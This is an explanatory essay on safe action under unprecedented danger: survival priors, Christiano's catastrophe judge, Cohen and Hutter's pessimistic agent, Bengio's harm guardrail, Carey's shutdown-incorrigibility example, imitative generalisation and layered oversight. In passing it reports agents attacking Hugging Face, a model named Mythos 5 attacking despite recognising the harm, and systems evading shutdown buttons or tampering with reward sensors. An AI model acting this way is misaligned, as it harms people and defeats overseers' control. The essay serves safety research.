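People have survived every new technology so far, but that is weaker evidence than it seems for a prior on which new technologies rarely destroy everyone.

Even an ordinary safe record is weak evidence about small risks. Suppose the yearly risk of nuclear war has been either 1% or 0.1%. The chance of going 80 years without one is about 45% in the first case and 92% in the second, so the safe record favours the lower risk by only about two to one. Someone who began with even odds would still give the higher risk a probability of about a third.

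A record without disaster can also include warnings. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. That day still counts as one without nuclear war, but the incident is evidence that the risk was higher than someone who knew only the count would think.

Catastrophes that kill everyone raise a further difficulty, which philosophers call an observation selection effect. Suppose the risk of extinction has been either 1% or 50% per century for ten centuries. About 90% of worlds with the lower risk would survive, and about 0.1% of worlds with the higher risk. An outside observer who saw one of these worlds survive would have strong evidence that its risk was low. But the inhabitants could never have observed their own extinction, so in either kind of world, anyone alive to look back finds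 that it has not happened.

Philosophers disagree about how much people should discount a record of survival because only survivors can have one. If many safe and dangerous worlds exist and people could be in any of them, most survivors are in the safer ones, so survival is still evidence of safety. If there is only one world and its risk is unknown, the case for discounting the record is stronger. Evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's survival avoids the dispute. For example, craters on the Moon help astronomers estimate how often large asteroids strike, and people can study the extinctions of other species.

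Humans have survived for about 300,000 years. If natural events had a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone each year, the odds against surviving that long would be more than a trillion to one. So natural risks must be fairly low, unless the selection effect explains our survival. But this record does not cover mirror bacteria, because nobody has ever made them.

### A judge for imagined episodes

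If an agent cannot learn about a danger from its own past, it might practise on disasters that have not happened. Christiano described a way to do this in 2016. The agent acts in episodes, each of which produces a reward and a transcript of what the agent observed and did. During training, a judge can read any transcript and decide whether it is catastrophic. The judge can also read transcripts of invented episodes, so training can start before the agent has acted in the real world.

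A transcript counts as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible enough that people could expect it to cope with them. Once the agent is acting in the real world, it has no time to consult the judge, and a single catastrophe means failure. Christiano assumes that some policy never produces a catastrophic transcript, whatever the world does. The aim is to do as well as the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision.

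With unlimited calls to the judge, the solution is simple:

1. Run the agent in every possible environment and have the judge read each transcript.
2. If a transcript is catastrophic, add it to the agent's training data with a reward of −1, and start again.
3. When no catastrophic transcripts are left, let the agent act for one real episode.

Christiano shows that a competent learner needs only a limited number of corrections. The main obstacle is finding the situations that call for correction, because an episode with 100 observations, each with ten possible values, can unfold in 10¹⁰⁰ ways.

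Christiano therefore suggested replacing the search with an opponent, a second AI system that plays the part of the environment and earns a reward when it leads the agent into a catastrophe. Before each real episode the two play a fixed number of games, and the agent trains on any that it loses. If the opponent would succeed in one game in 1,000, it has about a 5% chance of failing in 3,000 games in a row. A long run without a catastrophe is therefore fairly good evidence that the agent rarely fails against that opponent, but it is no evidence about situations that the opponent cannot produce. Christiano thought that the method had serious problems and would not work on its own, though it could be combined with others. Anthropic asks what would make it reasonable to deploy a model widely if it could carry out extremely harmful actions but generally avoids them in controlled tests, and this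 kind of training leaves that question open.

Under this approach, the judge has to supply the prior about what is dangerous, instead of the agent. The agent can learn to avoid something that has never happened, provided the judge recognises the danger in an invented transcript. Suppose a transcript shows an agent helping a laboratory to assemble a mirror-image cell. A biologist in 2015 would probably have approved it as ambitious research, but one who had read the 2024 warning about such cells would stop it.

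One commenter noticed a problem with assuming that some policy is always safe. If the judge looked only at outcomes, no policy could pass, because there would always be an environment in which the disaster happened whatever the agent did. So the judge has to ask whether anyone could have known that the agent's actions would cause harm. By that standard, an agent that released a compound nobody could have known was toxic made no catastrophic decision. The method therefore trains agents to avoid only the dangers that somebody could foresee.

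Christiano thinks the judge may be a person when the AI system is weak. A powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look inoffensive to a person, so he wants its judge to be a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the system in training and has a good way of understanding what that system is doing. This is demanding when the system in training is the most capable one in existence, because the team would have to use several systems together or spend more time on each decision to surpass it. The team's AI systems may also have the same gaps as the system in training if they learned from the same text.

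### Output that people cannot readily check

A judge also needs to read all the available evidence. People can quickly fall behind when agents exchange messages over a long period, as several seem to have done in a recent attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. If 100 agents each wrote 100 messages, a person who spent a minute on each would need about 167 hours to read them all, or about a month of full-time work. A judge who read only one agent's transcript would see only part of what the group was doing.

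Someone investigating an attack afterwards can work backwards from the known damage, but a judge who must decide in advance cannot. Software can search for suspicious messages, but somebody has to decide what counts as suspicious, and a search for known kinds of attack may miss a new kind.

More reading time would not always be enough. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, whatever its length or source, but nobody can check in the same way that a new organism will stay harmless for fifty years. Kosoy made a related point to a reader who feared that her method would give up on long-term predictions because people can easily test only short-term ones. She replied that the agent could still make long-term predictions, but that testing cannot settle some uncertainties when there are traps. In those cases the agent has to rely on what it learned from its mentor, which in the end is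 human judgement.

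## Can caution replace knowledge of the danger?

When neither testing nor a teacher can settle whether an action is fatal, an agent can still refuse to assume that it is safe. A robot that has watched the cleaner may not know that descaler on wet bleach gives off chlorine gas, but it can notice that it has never seen anyone combine them. Cohen and Hutter designed a mathematical agent with this kind of caution. It has no list of dangers and judges each plan by the worst result it finds plausible.

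### How the pessimistic agent chooses

The agent keeps a list of possible environments and another of ways its mentor might behave. It updates the probabilities of both by Bayes' rule. A number β, between 0 and 1, sets how pessimistic it is. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It ranks the environments from most to least probable, given everything it has seen.
2. It keeps environments from the top of the ranking until those it has kept hold more than a fraction β of its belief, and ignores the rest for this step.
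3. For every possible policy, it works out the expected future reward in each environment it kept, and takes the lowest figure.
4. It picks the policy whose lowest figure is highest.
5. It decides whether to follow that policy or hand over to the mentor.

Suppose a farm robot can spread the usual fertiliser or a new one, and considers three hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Belief | Value of the usual fertiliser | Value of the new one |
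|---|---|---|---|
| The new one works very well | 80% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| The new one works slightly better | 15% | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| The new one ruins the soil for good | 5% | 0.6 | 0 |

With β at 0.9, the robot keeps the first two hypotheses, which together hold 95% of its belief. The worst case for the new fertiliser is then 0.7, which is better than 0.6, so the robot spreads it. With β at 0.97, the robot must also keep the third hypothesis, so the worst case drops to 0 and the robot stays with the usual fertiliser. A Bayes-optimal robot would average the three hypotheses, value the new fertiliser at 0.825 and spread it.

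Like the fearful agent in the button example, the more cautious robot never tests its belief itself, but its mentor, the farmer, can. At each step the robot draws one environment and one model of the farmer at random, in proportion to its beliefs, and works out how well that farmer would do there. It also draws a random positive number, for instance between 0 and 2, and hands control to the farmer if the farmer's result would exceed the robot's own worst-case result by more than that number. If the robot thinks the farmer is equally likely to use either product, the chance of handing over is about 6% a season. If the farmer then spreads the new fertiliser and the soil survives, the robot rules out the third hypothesis and uses the new product from then on.

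The agent also hands control to the mentor whenever its best policy has a worst-case value of 0. In the two-button case, it would normally treat both worlds as plausible, so either button might ruin it, and it would call the mentor instead of guessing. Plaut and colleagues call this case "Heaven or Hell" because an untried action might lead to either. The pessimistic agent gives up on any paradise that it would have to discover by itself. Cohen and Hutter adapted it from an earlier optimistic agent, which planned for the best plausible environment in order to explore.

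In the long run, the agent's policy provably does at least as well as the mentor's, and the probability that the agent hands control to the mentor goes to zero. Neither result gives a time by which this happens.

### A theorem about first times

The main safety result concerns any event E that has never happened. If β is high enough, then probably the agent will never be the first to cause E, and E will happen only if the mentor causes it first.

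The proof constructs an environment μ_E that behaves exactly like the true environment μ until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. Until E happens, the two predict the same experience, so no amount of experience can rule out μ_E. The same sort of hypothesis keeps a paranoid Bayesian agent from lifting its left arm. If β is high enough, the agent still considers μ_E, so any action that would cause E has a worst case of 0. The agent therefore does something else, or hands over if nothing has a better worst case.

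If w(μ_E) is the twin's prior weight, then

$$P(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ first}) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

For a twin with a weight of one in 10,000, setting β to 0.999999 keeps the chance of failure to at most 1%.

E appears only in the proof. The designers choose β and a class of environments, and the class contains a twin for every event it can detect, so they do not have to describe the event or even have thought of it. A sufficiently pessimistic robot could improve on the cleaner's routine and still be unlikely to put descaler on wet bleach, although neither she nor the designers knew of the gas. Cohen and Hutter also show that, as β approaches 1, the agent becomes less likely to take any action that the mentor would never take.

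The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The true environment must be in the agent's class. Cohen and Hutter use all environments that a program can simulate within chosen limits on time and memory, so this is a mild assumption if the limits are generous.
- The class must be able to detect the event. Some program within slightly tighter limits must be able to tell, from the agent's history and its next action, whether E is about to happen. Nobody has to write that program. But if the cleaner has put down bleach that the robot cannot sense, nothing in the robot's history distinguishes a fatal spray of descaler from a harmless one.
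- The agent must calculate its beliefs exactly. That is feasible only for very simple classes, and Cohen and Hutter offer the design as a model for practical approximations.
- People must trust the mentor not to cause the event, since the theorem does not limit what the mentor does.

The protection also depends on the event E. If the prior favours short programs, each extra bit needed to recognise E halves the twin's weight. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, so that the agent comes to believe strongly in the true environment. Suppose this raises the true environment's weight to 0.5, and the designers want 99% protection.

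| Bits needed to recognise the event | Share of its belief that the agent may ignore |
|---|---|
| 10 | About 1 in 200,000 |
| 20 | About 1 in 200 million |
| 30 | About 1 in 200 billion |

In another example from Cohen and Hutter, the mentor tosses a fair coin to pick heads, which earns 1, or tails, which earns 1/2. Whatever the value of β, the agent comes to pick heads more than half the time. An observer will eventually be 99% sure that something other than a fair coin is choosing, which would probably never have happened with the mentor alone. Yet by the theorem, a very pessimistic agent is unlikely to make the choice that pushes the observer past 99%, so the mentor must usually make it, on one of the occasions when the agent hands over. The theorem limits the agent's last move but not the moves that lead up to it. This outcome is harmless, but an agent could set up a disaster without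 doing anything unprecedented itself, and an unsuspecting mentor could then complete it. The reader who worried about a half-built nuclear reactor described such a case.

### Bounding the chance of harm

A guardrail outside the agent can also provide caution by rejecting proposed actions whose chance of harm is too high. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study this approach in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They describe a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence, where one unknown member is right. A vote goes wrong if that member is in the minority, but the highest forecast of harm from any member is never lower than the right member's.

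Real theories are not equally plausible, so the guardrail drops the weak ones. It ranks them by probability and keeps a theory if it holds at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and everything above it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following then holds at every step:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \;\le\; \max_{\text{theories kept}} P(\text{harm} \mid \text{theory})$$

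This requires α to be smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory. If that prior probability is 1% and δ is 5%, α must be below 0.0005.

Suppose the three fertiliser hypotheses put the chance of lasting damage at 0.1%, 2% and 90%, and the third has 5% of the total probability. With α at 0.1, the guardrail drops the third hypothesis and calculates a risk of at most 2%. With α at 0.01, it keeps the hypothesis and calculates 90%. An average weighted by probability gives about 5%. If the limit is 10%, only the guardrail with α at 0.01 rejects the new fertiliser.

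Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a small simulation. An agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps, and a hidden pattern determined each action's average reward. A reward above a certain size caused an explosion that ended the run, so seeking high rewards made the agent less safe. Over 10,000 runs, a guardrail with α near 0 rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rejected few actions, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The bound worked as the mathematics predicted, but the simulation gives no evidence that it beats a simple average at a useful setting of α.

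Considering the worst case can also guard against uncertainty about what counts as harm. Under one theory, harm might count whenever it occurs, and under another, only when a sensor records it. The two theories agree while the sensor works, so evidence from that period cannot show which is right, and a guardrail with a small enough α keeps both in use. If the first theory counts tampering with the sensor as harm, the guardrail can reject the first attempt to tamper. Cohen and Hutter make a similar argument about an agent that could seize the keyboard on which people enter its rewards. They add that this argument is informal and that the reasons for worry deserve more weight than the reassurance.

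### The Scientist AI

The guardrail needs reliable estimates of harm from a system with no stake in the outcome. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build such a system, called the Scientist AI. LawZero compares it to an ideal scientist who understands the laws of nature without preferring one outcome to another.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the design. The predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true, given its training data. To stop it from merely imitating people, the developers would first rewrite most text as a record of who claimed what. "This solvent is harmless" would become "the manufacturer wrote that this solvent is harmless", and the predictor would estimate separately whether that is true. Training would never reward a prediction for its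 effects on the world, because that could teach the predictor to steer events. A guardrail then uses the predictor to compare the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it.

Their theorem shows that the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the data equally well, multiplied by the factor by which training could increase that share. If the share is one in a million and training raises it at most a hundredfold, the chance is at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers are small, because serious harm would require many coordinated false answers that nothing in training encourages. Nobody has measured either number for a real system.

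The theorem covers misleading predictors but not harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data. Bengio and colleagues state that the data may not contain enough information to recognise a given hazard, and that their theorems do not settle this. If no text or measurement bears on a danger, even the most honest predictor will not identify it. At best it will report its uncertainty, and the guardrail can then be cautious.

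By late 2026 the programme was mainly theoretical. The 2026 paper specifies what the rewriting step must achieve but does not give a complete algorithm for it. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing power from Nvidia for training and evaluating core components at scale. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an enthusiastic article from November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The size of the guardrail may also be a problem. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio as saying that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, so it would need training on the scale of the leading models.

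### What caution costs

Nearly everything an agent does is new in some respect, whether it sends a letter nobody has sent before or walks across a room at a moment that has never occurred. If it treated everything new as possibly fatal, it could only repeat the past or call its mentor.

Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids this extreme because it ignores the least probable hypotheses. "The first letter to this customer about a blue kettle on a wet Tuesday is fatal" takes many bits to describe, so that hypothesis has very little weight. "The first dose of this drug is fatal" is shorter and more likely to stay on the list. This seems a sensible rule of thumb, but an action's danger does not depend on how long it takes to describe. Specifying one combination of three chemicals from 100 takes about 17 bits, whether the combination is deadly or harmless. An agent cautious enough to avoid the deadly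 one will also avoid nearly all of the other 161,699 that the mentor has not already used.

Cohen and Hutter still expect a pessimistic agent to be useful. They argue informally that an agent with β at 0.99 should act on any pattern it is more than 99% sure of, and that people often fail to notice such patterns. That seems plausible, but at that setting the theorem does not protect against any event whose twin has a prior weight below 1%. The values of β required in the table above are much closer to 1, and nobody has established how useful the agent would be at those values.

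An older kind of pessimistic agent, proposed in the 1990s, plans for the worst possible result of each action. Cohen and Hutter report that Gaskett found in experiments in 2003 that such extreme pessimism did more harm than good. This could happen because, if every route to the shops carries some tiny chance of a fatal accident, every route has the same worst case, and the agent has no reason to prefer the pavement to the motorway. Gaskett's alternative assumed that, at each future step, the agent would take the worst action with some fixed probability and the best one otherwise. Cohen and Hutter's agent takes the worst case only across hypotheses. Within each hypothesis it averages, so a one-in-a-million accident counts as one in a million. This solves the motorway problem, but the agent can still be useless if β is so high that its list includes a hypothesis under which every action is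 bad.

Doing nothing can also be catastrophic. Suppose a robot in a burning building has never used a fire hose. If its list includes "the first use of the hose is fatal", using the hose has a worst case of 0. Standing back might be worth 0.1, so the robot's rule makes it stand back. If the robot believes that the mentor could save the building, an outcome worth 0.9, the gap between that and standing back is 0.8. The random rule from the fertiliser example then gives a 40% chance of handing over at each step, or 78% within three steps. But this helps only if someone answers in time and knows what to do, which is least likely in an unprecedented emergency.

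The Scientist AI's guardrail accounts for the risk of inaction more directly. Suppose a patient has a 60% chance of dying without an operation and a 30% chance with it. A rule that forbids anything with more than a 10% risk of death would forbid the operation. A guardrail that compares the two risks would allow it, since the operation halves the chance of death. The comparison depends on good estimates of both risks, which may not be available for a new disease.

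There is also a mathematical limit on how selective a guardrail can be. According to *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), which concerns language models that can produce any finite text, a program can block every forbidden output and pass every permissible one only if some algorithm can decide which is which. For some precisely stated policies no such algorithm exists, so a guardrail that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many harmless outputs. The proof does not show how often this happens in practice. But withholding an answer can itself be dangerous, for example when a nurse needs to know the lethal dose of a drug that a patient has just swallowed.

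Somebody also has to choose how much risk to accept, even with perfect knowledge of the danger. In the simulation with explosions, one guardrail was given the true theory, which would normally be unknown. It prevented nearly all explosions when the limit was low enough, but with a limit of 10% per action the agent still had a high chance of being blown up. If every action carried exactly that risk, 93% of 25-step runs would end in an explosion.

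The difficulty is greater with β, because designers cannot check their choice in advance. The formula depends on the weight of the twin for an event that nobody has described. To know whether β is high enough, designers would need at least a rough idea of how complicated the unknown danger is.

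## Does supplying the prior solve the alignment problem or move it?

Choosing how pessimistic an agent should be requires some knowledge of the dangers it may meet. Similarly, Kosoy's agent needs a mentor who never enters a trap, a guardrail needs a prior that gives the true theory enough weight, and an impact penalty needs somebody to judge which effects matter. A sceptic can argue that each method moves the difficulty to whoever provides this knowledge.

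### The relocation argument

The sceptic's argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. An agent that can make a fatal mistake cannot act safely without a danger prior.
2. Whoever supplies the danger prior must know which acts are catastrophic, or know whom to trust about it.
3. That knowledge is the hard part of the alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI system to do what people want, including in situations they did not foresee.
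4. So supplying the prior does not solve the alignment problem, but moves it from the agent to the supplier.

The two-button case supports the claim that a safe agent needs a danger prior, but the claim is slightly too strong. An agent can learn about some dangers from milder versions, as the robot did from its short falls. The knowledge can also be outside the agent, with a person who has an off-switch or a judge during training. But something still has to separate the fatal acts from the others before the agent takes one. Otherwise, the agent has to refuse nearly everything new.

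Evolution is a counterexample to the claim that the supplier must know which acts are catastrophic. Mice evolved to run from a growing shadow without anyone knowing that it signals danger. But this took the deaths of many mice, and a human supplier can't learn which acts are catastrophic by letting catastrophes happen. She may still need less knowledge than the claim suggests. A patient choosing between two surgeons does not have to know which cuts are fatal. If one loses 1% of patients and the other 10%, the patient can usually tell them apart from their records after 100 operations each. The records are much weaker evidence about an operation that neither surgeon has done, so it is harder to learn whom to trust about novel dangers than about familiar ones.

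Knowing what is dangerous is the hard part of alignment for some catastrophes but not for others. Asking the owner would have saved the deleted backup, but protecting a population from being manipulated into contentment would require an account of manipulation that nobody has. Getting an agent to act on a correct danger prior is a separate part of the problem, which a better supplier would not solve. Mythos 5 usually answered that its attack would harm a real person, but it attacked anyway.

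### A wrong prior and an off-switch

If people could always stop an agent, a bad prior would matter much less. In 2017 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that an agent that is unsure what people want can have a reason to accept shutdown. Suppose a robot estimates that an action has a 60% chance of being worth 1 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −2. Acting is worth −0.2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. The robot does best by proposing the action and leaving its owner able to switch it off, which is worth 0.6 because she will stop it in the bad case.

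Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed how this incentive can disappear. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries to learn a person's reward function by interacting with her. In Carey's example, only the person knows a number θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The system chooses between a safe act worth 1 and a risky act worth

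$$2 - 52\,\theta$$

The risky act is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. There is a 10% chance that the programmers have made a sign error, so that the system calculates the act's value as 2 + 52θ instead of 2 − 52θ. The faulty calculation gives 2 or 54, and the system takes the risky act whatever the person recommends.

The faulty system meets θ = 1 in 5% of cases, and the loss of 50 in those cases lowers the average result by 2.5. The most anyone can earn is 2, so the average is negative even if the person gives the best possible advice.

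Adding a shutdown button doesn't help. The person can order the system to stop before the harm occurs, and stopping is worth 0. But the system treats her order as evidence about θ, and under its faulty reward function continuing is better for both values of θ, so it continues whatever it infers from the order.

Carey then considers a system that programmers have hard-coded to obey the shutdown order. The person can always recommend the safe act and order a shutdown if the system does something else. She gets 1 in the 90% of cases where the system works and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.9. But if the faulty system can take a route on which the button does not work, it takes that route and she again loses 50.

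Rewarding the system for shutting down doesn't reliably fix this. If the reward is large, even a working system shuts down, and the person gets nothing. If the reward exactly equals what the system would otherwise expect, small details decide the result. The system accepts the button if avoiding it would slightly reduce its expected reward, and avoids it if, say, it can make some small use of the button's parts.

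The fault here is in the reward function, but Carey notes that a trivial change to the example would produce the same failure from a wrong prior. Suppose that the reward function is correct but the programmers set the initial probability that θ is 1 at one in a million. The person orders a shutdown, and the system believes that people give this order by mistake one time in 200. The order raises the probability that θ is 1 to about one in 5,000, but stopping is the better choice only above one in 26, so the system continues. The off-switch therefore works only if the prior already gives enough probability to the danger that the switch is there for. If the programmers had started at one in 1,000, the same order would have stopped the system.

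Carey chose numbers that make the loss outweigh the gains. With a 1% chance of a sign error, the same game would be worth playing on average, although a real catastrophe could be far worse than the loss of 50 in the example. The example shows how the mechanism works but not how often it would occur.

One might test the system's model before trusting it, using a proposal that Carey discusses. The system obeys for a while, checks whether it can predict the person's choices, and acts for itself only if it can. But a system with a faulty model could pass this test. Carey imagines one that cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. It sees the person choose "the action" every time, predicts her choices perfectly, and then performs the bad action forever.

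A system can also be uncertain about the wrong thing. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI system that plans to fill the universe with paperclips and is unsure only which colour people like best. It has a reason to consult people only until it learns the answer. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. A defender can reply that a system that had correctly learned what people want would do no harm by ignoring them. That is fair, but it assumes that the prior included the truth, and people want an off-switch mainly in case it did not.

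Even with a good prior over preferences, a system needs rules for learning from behaviour. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* points out that preferences are not simply facts about the universe, so a system needs bridging assumptions to infer what people want from what they do. If a diner orders Sichuan hot pot, her order counts as evidence that she likes it only if the system assumes that people usually order what they like. The knowledge that is hard to supply can go unnoticed in these assumptions as easily as in the prior.

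According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), some researchers regard shutdown that depends on the agent's uncertainty as a feature, while Carey regards it as a bug. A robot that always obeyed would also obey mistaken orders. *Human Control* (2023) later proved that an uncertain agent does shut down when it should under certain conditions. Two of these are demanding for an emergency mechanism: the person must never ask for an unnecessary shutdown, and the agent must know what she has observed.

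### Learning people's own prior

If the programmers' prior is the weak point, one remedy is to get the prior from people more systematically. Christiano proposed this in 2020 because he thought neural networks generalise from the wrong prior. Many rules can fit the same training data, and a network's design and training procedure determine which one it learns. This tendency to learn some rules over others acts as a prior, although nobody wrote it down and people might not endorse it.

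Barnes, in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, uses pictures of dogs to illustrate the problem. Every husky in the training pictures stands on snow. A network might learn that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or that "husky" means a lot of white pixels at the bottom of the picture. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, but only the first recognises a husky on grass. A person would favour the first rule at once. The agent that learned to go right instead of getting the coin made the same sort of mistake.

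Christiano's method, also called imitative generalisation, looks for a set of background assumptions, Z, that people find plausible and that, in their judgement, explains the data. With D as the set of known cases x and answers y, it chooses

$$Z^* = \arg\max_Z \Big[\log P_H(Z) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log P_H(y \mid x, Z)\Big]$$

P_H(Z) is the probability people give to the assumptions Z before seeing the data. P_H(y | x, Z) is the probability they would give to the answer y in case x if Z were true. This is Bayes' rule in logarithms, with people supplying both the prior and the forecasts.

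Suppose the data are ten records of rooms with gas heaters, and each record lists who fell ill. By coincidence, every room with shut windows also had green curtains. The probabilities below are invented.

| Assumptions (Z) | Plausibility to people | Probability given to each recorded answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaters make people ill in shut rooms | 10% | 90% | −3.4 |
| Green curtains make people ill | 0.01% | 90% | −10.3 |
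| Illness strikes half the rooms at random | 50% | 50% | −7.6 |

People choose the heater explanation, so they would expect danger in a shut room with white curtains. The data could not distinguish heaters from curtains, so the choice came entirely from what people found plausible.

In practice there would be far too much data for anyone to read, so networks would do most of the work:

1. People judge how plausible various assumptions are, and how likely particular answers would be if those assumptions were true. Networks learn to copy both judgements.
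2. A search uses these networks to find the Z with the highest score.
3. People use the winning Z to predict the answers for a random sample of the new cases.
4. A network learns to copy these predictions and handles the remaining new cases.

The final network works only on the same kind of cases it trained on. People use Z to generalize from the old cases to the new kind.

### Who judges the assumptions?

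Barnes calls the method a research proposal rather than an algorithm. One difficulty is how to express Z. A few pages of text might be enough for dog breeds, but Barnes doubts that text can convey everything a vision network knows about images, and asks how anyone would explain protein folding this way. Searching through long texts for the best one is also hard.

Z could instead be a network with notes on what its parts do, such as "this unit detects dog ears". But the notes may be wrong. Labeling the snow detector a husky detector would work just as well on the training pictures, and a person would have to notice that it doesn't respond to ears, tail or fur. Christiano later came to expect that Z would need to be about as large as the network it competes with.

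The larger Z is, the harder it is to judge. If Z contains 1,000 independent statements and each is 99% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is about one in 23,000. Real statements depend on one another, so a judge also has to consider how they fit together, and checking them in small groups can miss a contradiction. If three people each claim to have travelled in the same two-seat car on the same trip, any two of them could be telling the truth, but not all three. Christiano hopes that AI systems can help people judge a large Z by breaking it into smaller questions or debating its weak points. People would then need to be able to trust those systems.

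The last step does not protect against rare failures either. Suppose a network answers 1,000 cases in training and 10,000 in use, and each answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being catastrophic. The network has about a 90% chance of giving no catastrophic answers in training, and about a 63% chance of giving at least one in use. When a reader raised this, Christiano agreed that the method controls only average quality. He saw it as reducing the problem to one of rare failures, which would need a separate remedy.

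There are also doubts about whether the networks' prior is as dangerous as Christiano thinks. He worried that a learner with a poor prior may do better by developing a component that reasons well and has its own goals, and that this component could predict accurately until nobody was able to check. This resembles his argument about agents inside the universal prior, and he wrote that it was unclear how serious the problem would be in practice. *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* objects that universal priors differ in how well they predict, so a bad one is no evidence against the best possible predictor. This holds for an ideal predictor, but it doesn't show that training would find one. Any successful remedy for hidden goals might also deal with bad priors, which would make this elaborate procedure unnecessary.

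The method has a simpler limit with novel dangers. If every room in the heater records had been well aired, the data would contain no evidence about shut rooms. The answer would then depend on how plausible people found it that a heater gives off a deadly gas with no smell, and people who had never heard of such a gas might find a danger involving green curtains only slightly less likely.

### When moving a problem makes it smaller

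The sceptic concludes that supplying the prior moves the alignment problem, but the problem that remains may be much smaller. Kosoy's agent can learn which lever is best from a mentor who picks at random among the harmless ones. The agent ends up knowing more than its supplier did, so supplying the prior does more than transfer the supplier's knowledge.

Carey recommends a similar reduction. If safe shutdown depends on the whole prior, the whole reward function and the system's way of classifying actions, a single error in any of them can make it fail. He would prefer a small module that detects the shutdown order and overrides everything else, with code short enough for people to verify rigorously. The system must also have no incentive to remove the module, and some small incentive to keep it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* takes a related approach. It argues that no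 single reward total can meet all the usual requirements for accepting correction in every environment of a certain kind, so it gives shutdown and other safety matters separate rewards, which the agent puts ahead of its task reward.

This reply fails when solving the small problem requires solving the large one. "Build a judge that recognises catastrophes" is a short instruction, but following it in the case of the contented population requires settling the whole dispute about manipulation. The reply also fails when the agent can bypass the small part, as Carey's faulty system does when there is a route without a button. And a verified module will carry out an order to stop, but somebody must know when to give it. In the mirror-bacteria case, people needed expert argument to see that there was anything to stop.

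### When checking is easier than finding

The supplier may not need to discover the dangers herself if she can check the ones that others report. A chemist testing one mixture a day would need about 443 years to test all 161,700 three-way mixtures of 100 household chemicals. If an AI system reported that one of them was deadly, she could check that report in a day.

The advantage depends on the number of false alarms. With 10,000 false alarms for each real danger, she is back to 27 years. The advantage also applies only to claims of danger, because one bad laboratory result confirms that a mixture is deadly, but no single test confirms that a new chemical is safe with everything else. An agent that reports some dangers and misses others will pass this kind of check.

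Much current alignment work relies on checking AI outputs. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examine when each of seven techniques would fail. In four of them, people or AI systems judge outputs and training favours the ones they prefer. All four are likely to fail if judging a task is not much easier than doing it. In debate, one of the four, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, on the assumption that the truth is easier to defend. Dung and Mai suspect that debate stops working at some level of AI ability, since gorillas could not judge a debate between people in any format.

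We can't check a prior by experiment when the test would itself cause the catastrophe, as with mirror bacteria. We can then check it only with another argument, which has the weaknesses that Ord and colleagues described.

### Layers that cover one another's gaps

No source has to be complete if another covers what it misses. The cleaner didn't know that mixing bleach and descaler releases gas, but plenty of safety leaflets mention it. The steam valve may not appear in any document, but the caretaker knows about it. A robot that had read the leaflets and could also ask the caretaker would avoid both accidents.

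Engineers call this defence in depth. Dung and Mai consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, the chance is 10%, the same as with one technique.

Most real cases lie in between. Suppose again that each layer fails 10% of the time, but there is a 1% chance that something defeats every layer at once.

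| Number of layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a 1% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1% |

The second layer reduces the risk a lot in both columns. After the third, almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause, and seven more layers hardly change it.

Dung and Mai find that the cheapest techniques share the most weaknesses. Training on human ratings, training on ratings by another AI system, and having a weaker model train a stronger one share almost all of them. The Scientist AI avoids most of these weaknesses, but it would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies have a reason not to use it. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it is based on judgements about the techniques rather than measurements.

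There are measurements for one kind of layer, in which one language model checks another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did accurate models from different companies. A model that graded the others overrated those less accurate than itself, because it accepted mistakes it would also have made.

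*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Both studies used ordinary test questions rather than judgements of danger, and newer models may differ. Still, the trend is a reason to doubt that a second model will notice what the first one missed.

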